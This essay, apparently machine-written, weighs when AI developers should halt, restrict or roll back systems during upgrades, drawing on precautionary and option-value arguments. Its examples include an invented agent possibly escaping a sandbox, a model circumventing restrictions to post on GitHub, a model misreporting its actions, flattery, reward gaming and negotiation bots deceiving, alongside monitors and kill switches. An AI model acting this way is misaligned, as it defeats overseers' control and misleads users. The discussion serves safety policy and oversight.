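# When AI developers should halt or change a running system during an upgrade: the arguments for and against caution

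## What developers interrupt, and what counts as a warning sign

AI developers sometimes intervene during an upgrade, meaning that they stop, restrict or change the system, because it has shown an ability or behaviour that nobody expected. An upgrade can mean training a new version, testing it, releasing it, or switching users between versions. People disagree about how readily a developer should intervene. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often warnings turn out to be right and what is lost by pausing, and partly about which mistakes are worse.

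In one invented case, a developer is a week away from releasing a new agent, an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task over many steps. In one of the last tests, the agent has to repair a program inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. The testers have removed a file that the repair needs, because they want to see whether the agent will report that it cannot do the job. The agent returns a working program with the missing file in place.

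Nobody can say at first how this happened. A tester may have left a copy of the file in the sandbox, in which case the test was faulty and the agent did nothing odd. The agent may have reconstructed the file from patterns it learned in training, which would be a new and perhaps harmless ability. Or it may have got out of the sandbox and fetched the file. Meanwhile, several hundred employees use the same model in their daily work, a training run for its successor is under way, and customers know the release date.

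The developer could read the logs and let everything else continue. It could also take away the agent's tools, cut the number of employees with access, move employees back to the previous version, try to train the behaviour out, halt the successor's run, or cancel the release. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on how far along the upgrade is.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides development into stages. In pre-training, a model processes an enormous amount of text, images and other data over weeks or months and gains broad general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that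 scores well. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as filters, a chat window and the tools that make it an agent. After deploying it inside or outside the company, they keep updating it. The stages overlap, and developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

New abilities can appear at any of these points. Developers don't specify which skills a model will learn in pre-training, so they find out afterwards what it can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of improvement comes from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so tests on a half-finished model may be a poor guide to the finished one. Tools also add abilities without changing the model.

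Internal use brings longer tasks and wider access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets its employees connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that the company acknowledges that this raises the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore sets different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

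Release puts the model in front of people who will try things the testers did not. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early account of how to respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour without changing the model. Agents that outside programmers had built on the model, and that used to stall after several minutes, suddenly become usable. Before long, a political opposition group is using some of them to destabilise a small country's government.

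Testing before release finds some of these problems but can miss others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models stopped at sandbox restrictions, while this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but results for the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to go on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model had found a way past the restrictions and posted its results there. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this persistence. Models also now distinguish a test from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until release.

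### The range of interventions

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the possible responses into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. These responses were meant for models that a company has released but still runs on computers it controls. The company can't enforce most of them once outsiders can download the model. Developers have since had to intervene before release as well, during training and internal use. Interventions before and after release can be listed together, roughly from mildest to most severe.

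1. Closer watching. The developer reads more logs, or adds a monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that watches a system's activity and raises alerts. An existing monitor can start at once and the developer can switch it off again just as fast. Watching alone leaves the system running as before. It becomes an intervention when the monitor can act: the one OpenAI built for its long-running model can pause a session until the user has looked at it and decided whether to continue.

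2. Removing tools or internet access. This is often a change of settings, so it is quick to make and in principle quick to reverse. In practice developers have been slow to give everything back. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company paused research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it then restored a narrower route for running code and reviewed jobs one by one.

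3. Limiting users. A company can block accounts, admit only people on an approved list, or cap the number of requests. The limit bites as soon as the list changes, and the company can lift it account by account.

4. Rollback, which means replacing a new version with the earlier one. It is fast if the old version is still ready to run, and the developer can undo it by releasing the new version again. It helps only if the old version lacks the fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues also allow for pulling earlier versions.

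5. Retraining. This is usually the slowest, since the developer has to find the cause, train again and then test again. A saved copy of the old model makes it reversible on paper. The harder part is knowing what else has changed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not in fact remove the ability to produce them.

6. Halting a run. A halt, or pause, stops a training run, a test or the use of a model and keeps open the option of restarting. The stop itself can take seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, an OpenAI service that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Restarting from a saved copy is technically simple, but the lost time is gone, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause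 in RL training that the company used to strengthen its safeguards.

7. Withdrawing a model. Before release this is only a decision not to publish, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an event that CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) covers. After release it can take hours or days. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. A developer can reverse a withdrawal unless it goes on to destroy the model.

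The severity of an intervention is a poor guide to how long it takes or whether it can be undone. Halting a run may sound more drastic than retraining, but it can take under a minute and leaves the model unchanged, whereas retraining takes much longer and produces a different model. Whether an intervention can be undone is also separate from whether the system's earlier actions can be. For example, OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

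Two parts of current practice go well beyond the 2023 list. One is the ability to stop a single job or session without interrupting the model's other work. Under OpenAI's Control Room, every research job carries an identifier, and the software that generates the model's output keeps checking whether that job may continue. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and OpenAI now has something close to that. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026) reports that a monitor watches every frontier model (the company's most capable ones) in training and can send the stop instruction.

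The other addition is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe under stated assumptions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. Raj reports that OpenAI already requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. These presumably fall some way short of the aviation standard, but they still mean that someone has to argue for restarting a job after a halt.

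### Three kinds of warning sign

A warning sign is an observation suggesting that a system can do, or is doing, something dangerous that its developer did not intend. A warning sign is a false alarm if there is no real danger. A miss is a real danger that produced no warning sign, or whose warning sign nobody acted on.

The most orderly warning sign is a test score near a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds in published policies known as safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies and lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements they share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company commits not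 to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Even when a developer has chosen the measure and the response beforehand, the warning sign may be unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI reported only "preliminary evidence" that its upcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Test scores also don't show what a model will do unasked, because they measure what it can do when testers ask.

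Unexpected conduct by an agent, as in the invented case, bears on that second point, but its cause is often unclear, which weakens it as evidence. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere gave a routine security exercise to Qwen, a Chinese model. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but later in the exercise it tried to send a small piece of test data to an outside server. The sandbox blocked the attempt. Mehr News' *تلاش مدل هوش مصنوعی کوهر برای ارسال داده به سرور خارجی* (2026) reports that researchers soon dismissed sabotage and suspected a quirk of cluttered training environments, while Cohere said it could not tell for certain whether the behaviour was deliberate. The innocent explanation is more likely, but it is only partly reassuring, because a model whose actions depart from its stated plan is harder to supervise whatever the reason.

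Complaints from testers and users are another warning sign. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after users circulated screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote. One person said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), which recounts the episode, adds that OpenAI blamed the weight it had given to users' immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up button. User feedback had therefore helped cause the fault as well as expose it. Complaints come from real use, which no test fully reproduces, but they reach the developer only after people have met the problem, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count.

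Conduct that first surprises developers can later become something they test for. OpenAI, for example, turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests that its staff could score. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned conduct. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reads these as ordinary faults and sees no new tendency to "go rogue".

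*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a way to decide whether an observation is worth reporting without knowing its cause. Developers would write a case for why a system does not threaten national security, and an incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The same idea works for a safety case. Whichever of the three explanations is correct in the invented example, the finished task counts against something the developer believed: that its test was sound, that it knew the agent's abilities, or that its sandbox had no way out. Whether the event reflects real danger is a separate question that depends partly on how rare real danger is among such events.

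### Two meanings of caution

Caution can be a reason not to intervene, although the word usually suggests stopping the system. A person who is cautious about the system will see doubt as a reason to halt it, because one of the three explanations is an escape and the developer cannot yet rule it out. Someone who is cautious about intervening takes the same doubt as a reason to hold back, or at least to check first what the intervention would do, and may end up leaving the system alone.

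One good reason for the second attitude is that shutting down the sandbox in a hurry could erase the logs needed to distinguish a stray file from an escape. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* (2026), an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before anyone's preferred explanation can become the official one. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to be ready to shut models down, but warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and, in certain industries, cause deaths.

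Changing a model carries its own risk. Infobae reports that when OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT in October 2026 to give shorter and less flattering replies, the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of the company's measures. That was an ordinary product change, and a developer retraining a model in the last week before release would have less time to notice such a side effect.

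Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The developer in the example faces the same dilemma and has a week to resolve it. Some people would halt the system at the first credible sign of serious danger and investigate afterwards, because they think a needless pause does far less harm than a disaster. Others would keep the system running under watch until stronger evidence shows whether the danger is real or the test is faulty, because false alarms are common and halts are expensive. A third position is that the developer should choose an intervention that preserves the evidence, does not harm the people who rely on the system, and can be reversed if the alarm was false.

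## The case for halting at the first credible sign

People who favour an early halt make four main arguments. These rest on different premises, so a developer can reject one and accept another.

### Unequal stakes

If the developer in the invented case halts its agent and then finds that a tester had left a copy of the missing file in the sandbox, it has lost a few days. If it lets the agent carry on and the agent had found a way out of the sandbox, the result could be harm that can't be undone, such as an attack on an uninvolved company or a copy of the model on somebody else's computers. On this argument, the developer should accept many needless halts to avoid missing one real escape.

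A developer that halts a system unnecessarily will usually learn this from its own investigation and can then restart it. If the developer fails to halt when it should, it may learn of the mistake only from the damage.

The argument depends on four premises. The halt must be temporary and cause little disruption, and the possible harm must be severe and hard to undo. The sign must be credible, meaning that it makes the harm likely enough to matter. Finally, the halt must come in time, because stopping an agent achieves little once a copy of it is running elsewhere.

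The first premise is probably the weakest. Losing three days once is a small loss, but a developer that gets an alarm every week and halts for three days each time loses almost half its working time. People who make this argument therefore have to say which signs justify a halt. How probable the danger must be depends on how the harm done by halting compares with the harm it might prevent.

### Keeping the choice open

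Economists have formalized the idea that people should be slow to do what they cannot undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed a model of it for decisions about land, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates that model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner can develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, but the planner can still develop preserved land later. The planner learns what the land is worth in each use only at the start of the second period.

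The same structure fits a developer with a worrying test result. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the developer is about to publish a model for anyone to download, which it cannot undo, and it estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first week. From the second week on, a harmless model brings a benefit of 100 and a dangerous one does harm of 300. A week's investigation would show whether the model is dangerous.

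- Publishing now is worth 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30.
- Holding the model back for a week, learning nothing and then publishing is worth 80 − 60 = 20.
- Holding it back for a week, learning the answer and publishing only a harmless model is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80.

A developer that ignored the chance to learn would publish at once, since 30 is more than 20 and more than the zero it would get from cancelling. Once it takes learning into account, waiting is clearly better. Fisher defines option value as the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which here is 60. In his notation:

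option value = E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}

Here B₂(0,θ) is the second-period benefit if the land is still undeveloped, B₂(1,θ) is the benefit if it has been developed, θ is the unknown fact, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. In the first term the planner learns θ before choosing the better use, while in the second the planner chooses before learning θ. Choosing after learning θ can't be worse on average, so option value is never negative. This result doesn't assume an aversion to risk, so it applies even to a developer that is happy to gamble.

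In the example, the developer gives up 10 in the first week by waiting. The investigation needn't be very good to justify that loss. If it caught only one dangerous model in five and never flagged a harmless one as dangerous, holding the model back would be worth 32, slightly more than publishing now.

Two of the model's conditions matter a great deal for AI. The first is that delay can reduce the uncertainty. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on how economists should use the idea in cost-benefit analysis, explains that there is otherwise nothing to gain from delay. The second is irreversibility, which the chapter treats as a matter of degree, since a cleared forest may grow back in a poorer form. Publishing a model for download is about as irreversible as an upgrade can be. Giving an agent internet access is partly reversible, because the developer can cut the connection but can't recall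 what the agent has already sent. Continuing a training run inside a sealed sandbox is easy to reverse as long as the seal holds. The argument is therefore much stronger for delaying a release or withholding tools than for stopping a well-contained run.

The OECD found few attempts to measure option value. In one, Bulte and colleagues found that it justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. A developer's decision about whether to halt could likewise depend mostly on its estimates of the harm and the benefit, and only a little on the value of waiting.

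### No clearer signal may come

A developer might accept all this and still want a clearer sign before halting anything. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a reason to doubt that one will come. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, is about a different decision, which is when people should start preparing for AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

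In 1968, the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing about it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions of the experiment, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees a room full of calm people.

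Yudkowsky points out that visible smoke is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People still leave when an alarm rings, because everybody else has heard it too and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks there will never be such an alarm for AI. Every sign will remain "arguable", and respected people will dispute it until very late. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the conclusion of Yudkowsky's essay that those who hold off will act "too late to help much, in the best case".

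For a running system, the argument is that a warning sign will nearly always have an innocent explanation, so a developer that waits for an indisputable sign will never halt. The missing file is one example, since two of its three explanations are harmless. Cohere's experience with Qwen is another, since the researchers could not tell for certain whether the model had meant to send data out.

The argument is weaker here than in its original setting. Nobody can rehearse the arrival of human-level AI, but a developer can read the logs, rerun the test with every copy of the file removed, and quite possibly know within days what happened. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the one from option value, because if better evidence never comes, a halt gives the developer no information and no obvious point at which to restart. The two are compatible only if, as may well be usual, an investigation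 can settle a narrow question, such as where the file came from, but not a broader one, such as whether an agent this capable is safe to release.

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a partial remedy. People obey fire alarms because they have practised doing so since childhood, so people in a field could choose a somewhat arbitrary warning sign in advance and practise acting on it. Capability thresholds are roughly this kind of sign. Crossing one may not prove that a model is dangerous, but employees then have permission to treat it as dangerous.

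### A rule for ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* against weighing costs and benefits for one class of risks. Under their version of the precautionary principle, if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to the public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to act. They treat the principle as decisive only for ruin, meaning widespread and irrecoverable harm such as human extinction.

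Taleb and colleagues treat ruin separately from other harms partly because small risks of it accumulate. If every upgrade carried a 1 in 100 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 69 upgrades would be about even, and it would keep falling towards zero with further upgrades, although each one might have looked like a reasonable risk on its own. Ruin is also permanent. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how bad it is, so they count permanent destruction as infinitely bad. On that measure, any probability of ruin, however small, outweighs any finite benefit.

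The point about accumulation is correct if the risk stays the same. If safety work halved the risk with each upgrade, starting from 1 in 100, the total would never reach 2%. Treating the harm as infinite is harder to accept, because almost any action, including halting, could conceivably lead to catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of such variations. That helps with everyday actions, but a new AI system has no such record.

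Their argument about scepticism also applies to test results. Doubt about a forecast widens the range of possible outcomes, including the worst ones, so a sceptic should be more careful where ruin is possible. A developer that distrusts its own tests would then have a reason to halt, although people more often cite such doubts as a reason to carry on.

Taleb and colleagues wrote about crops and power stations and did not discuss AI. They mean their rule to be narrow. It applies when harm can spread through a connected system, which they think people can judge without knowing how probable the harm is. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and cross with wild plants. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because the damage from an accident is local and well studied.

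By that test, ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 called for ordinary risk management. It could hurt individual users badly, but the harm did not spread from one user to the next, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. An agent that can leave its sandbox and reach other computers is closer to the case of the crops, because the harm could spread and be harder to reverse.

Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing the source of a threat to adding something new to counteract it, because additions tend to have unforeseen effects. They do, however, approve of barriers that keep harm from spreading. For an AI developer, this favours halting a run or cutting off internet access over hurriedly retraining the model.

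### The "cannot rule out" decisions of 2025

In 2025 three developers acted on warning signs they could not confirm. Each worried that a model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon or, in some cases, a chemical, radiological or nuclear one.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including some on acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Testing takes longer as a model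 nears a threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating the model at release.

The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also made the model harder to steal and offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the safeguards. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic's accompanying announcement, explains that the company had to apply the higher standard unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Uncertainty was therefore a reason to apply safeguards, much as Taleb and colleagues would want. Anthropic could remove the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary.

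OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that the company rated the model's biological capability as High despite lacking "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for that rating. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, and quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating in almost the same words.

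Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model is getting close to a dangerous level of ability. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for weapons knowledge. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reports that the model had enough knowledge to help with some stages of some attacks but still had gaps, and that the company needed further study to say whether it had reached the dangerous level. Google released the model with filters on dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and the power to disable abusive accounts. It had an internal safety case that these measures dealt with the risks it had found.

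These decisions support an important part of the case for early halting, because three leading companies did not treat a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

These cases give much less support for halting itself, because all three companies went ahead with the release. The precautions also had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic had decided on its safeguards after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, partly to practise using them before they became necessary, and it expected them to add only moderate computing costs and block a small number of legitimate requests. OpenAI faced a harder choice with its Astra models in 2026, when caution meant giving up training time and a planned release.

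The decisions also would not satisfy the strict rule for ruin, which requires near-certainty about safety. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it knew how to fix. The safeguards were also aimed at people misusing a model and would do little about an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* criticises OpenAI for saying nothing about misalignment in the model itself. OpenAI also did not make clear whether it had put in place the security controls that a High rating calls for.

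### Precaution creates risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticized the precautionary principle on the grounds that precautions carry their own risks. If he is right, a rule against taking risks counts against the precaution as well as the danger, so developers can't decide what to do from that rule alone. For instance, a halt could delay a tool that defends hospitals against cyberattacks, or let a less careful developer take the lead.

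Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein does not distinguish local harm from global ruin. They give a similar answer to the objection that the principle would keep everyone at home for fear of crossing the road. A person who steps out at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake doesn't spread, and others may learn from it. If the rule covers only harms that are irreversible and can spread, it permits most precautions, because most can do only limited harm. Two weeks without a coding assistant is a limited harm, whereas a pandemic might not be.

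Supporters of genetically modified crops argue that doing without them could leave people short of food. Taleb and colleagues compare this to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and add that there are safer ways to feed people, such as turning less American corn into fuel. Their reply depends heavily on such alternatives. Where no good substitute exists, the rule requires people to accept a large and fairly certain loss to avoid a ruin that may be very unlikely.

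The reply has a bigger weakness when both choices could lead to disaster. If one company's halt let a careless rival build a dangerous system first, halting could also lead to irreversible disaster, and the rule would forbid both options. The OECD finds a similar problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and warming may be irreversible. Its answer is to include both in the calculation, which means returning to estimates of probability and cost. In AI, a halt of a few days is unlikely to change which company is ahead, but one with no end date might, so the reply to Sunstein is most convincing for a short halt with a set review date.

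## The case for waiting for stronger evidence

The disruption from frequent halts adds up, and some halts, such as cancelling a release, have no natural end. People who would wait for stronger evidence therefore want the evidence for a halt to be in proportion to the disruption it causes. They would stop one job for ten minutes on very little evidence but would need a great deal to cancel a release. They do not think that developers should ignore warning signs.

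In the case of the missing file, a developer who took this view would stop that one agent, copy the logs, search the sandbox for a stray copy and run the test again. It would let the successor's training run continue and employees keep their access, perhaps with an extra monitor, until it had some reason to think an escape was more likely than the two harmless explanations.

### Most surprises have ordinary causes

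New software often behaves oddly, usually because of a bug, a faulty test or a misread result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay in which they argue that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity. One agent was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle a small area indefinitely, because a gap in its instructions let it score points by hitting the targets there. An early version of the Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, which its developers had left out of their tests, apparently because they hadn't expected anyone to have them.

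A better-known case began at Facebook in June 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to bargain. Two bots saw the same five to seven books, hats and balls, but each had its own private point values. They had to agree in writing on how to divide the items, and neither scored anything if they failed. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised through reinforcement learning.

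In some early runs, the researchers rewarded the bots only for the deals they reached. Nothing in that reward favoured normal English, and the bots drifted away from it when both kept learning from each other. One wrote "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating the last two words. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times means wanting five copies of an item.

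The remedy was routine. The researchers froze one of the two bots so that the other always practised with a partner that wrote like a person. They also mixed in training on human text, with one such update for every four reinforcement learning updates. Facebook's announcement of the research, *Deal or no deal?*, mentioned both the drift and the remedy in passing.

About a month later, journalists began reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic". His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments that weren't producing them and changed the settings.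 He said that if that counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher did it whenever they stopped a job on a machine.

The researchers did halt some runs, without any evidence of danger. People who want stronger evidence would accept that decision, because the runs were no longer useful and little was lost by abandoning them. They object to the newspapers' inference that strange behaviour must be dangerous. The newspapers also missed a finding that matters more for safety. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to.

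A surprise with an ordinary cause can still be dangerous. The Facebook bots could only divide up imaginary books and hats, but the same mistake in the reward for an agent with internet access might do real damage. Examples like these also can't show how often a surprise is dangerous, especially since most predate today's agents. Still, they give a developer good reason to look for the cause before starting an expensive halt, if the system can't do much harm in the meantime.

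### What a needless halt costs

A halt loses training time, which hurts a developer more if rivals carry on, and it delays whatever good the new model would have done. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially concerned about computer security. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, so that programmers can fix the flaws before attackers find them. If developers withhold such abilities, defenders lose them, while determined attackers can train their own models.

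This argument is strongest when attackers can already get something comparable. It is much weaker for the first model with a new ability, because attackers may have no substitute for a while. Developers are also most likely to be surprised by such a model.

Some safety research also needs the newest models. In 2019, while developing software to detect text written by its language model GPT-2, OpenAI found that training the software on output from larger versions of the model made it more accurate. Halting all use of a new model can also prevent researchers from studying the behaviour that led to the halt. This is a reason to let researchers keep using the model under restrictions, but not to release it or continue training its successor.

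False alarms may also lead people to stop believing warnings. Suppose the developer cancels its release because of the missing file, then finds that a tester had left a copy in the sandbox. When an engineer next reports something odd, colleagues will remember the cancelled release, and a manager may demand proof that nobody can supply in time. Even a modest loss of trust would matter, since the next warning could be real.

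Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that a company called Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A detector that raises many false alarms can still miss many real cases.

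A developer can limit the damage to its credibility by claiming no more than it knows. If a test result turns out to be a mistake, "We have paused this job to check a test result" is still true, but "our model may have escaped" will look foolish. In 2019 the digital-rights group EFF criticized OpenAI on similar grounds, for hinting at the dangers of GPT-2 without backing them up. EFF took no side on whether the company should have withheld the model.

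### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general argument against stopping early in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes Wildavsky's opening claim that there are two basic ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". People who use trial and error accept small dangers and learn from them how to avoid bigger ones. Trial without error means nobody may try anything until they have shown it will do no harm.

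Wildavsky associated trial without error with what he called anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. He contrasted this with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large harms in advance, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

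One of his reasons was that prevention often moves a risk elsewhere. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. Contemporary Thinkers adds that most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error. A rule that requires everyone to follow today's safest practice also prevents people from discovering a safer one.

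The case of OpenAI's long-running model, which got around its restrictions to post on GitHub, fits Wildavsky's argument well. If OpenAI had refused to run the model until it could rule out surprises, it might never have learned that it needed to test for such persistence. The error was also small, although the company could not fully undo it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to AI policy. They think precaution suits AI poorly because people can't identify many of its risks before it is used. Their version of resilience still involves much preparation, including early warning systems, reports of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences where attacks would land.

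Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations like the earlier one, in which a developer put the chance that its model was dangerous at 20%. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. They argue that estimates of AI risk have neither basis and are guesses that can differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, the case for an early halt is less precise than it appears. But the case for waiting has the same problem, because nobody can judge what evidence would justify a halt without some idea of how likely and how bad the harm is.

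They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument applies mainly to governments. A company that halts its own model restricts other people much less, so it probably needs less justification than a legislature would.

Trial and error can be gradual. Companies developing self-driving cars tested them in increasingly realistic conditions, collecting data and trying again. This took over two decades because mistakes on the road can do such serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of these companies and find that Waymo, which expanded cautiously, did better than Cruise, which was more aggressive and had its licence revoked. A comparison of four companies is weak evidence, but it suggests that the size of each trial matters.

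### Staged release and GPT-2

A developer can keep its trials small by releasing a model in stages, starting with a few users or a weaker version. It watches what happens and then decides whether to go further. OpenAI made this approach well known with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. On familiar subjects, it produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts.

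OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses of the company's language model: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

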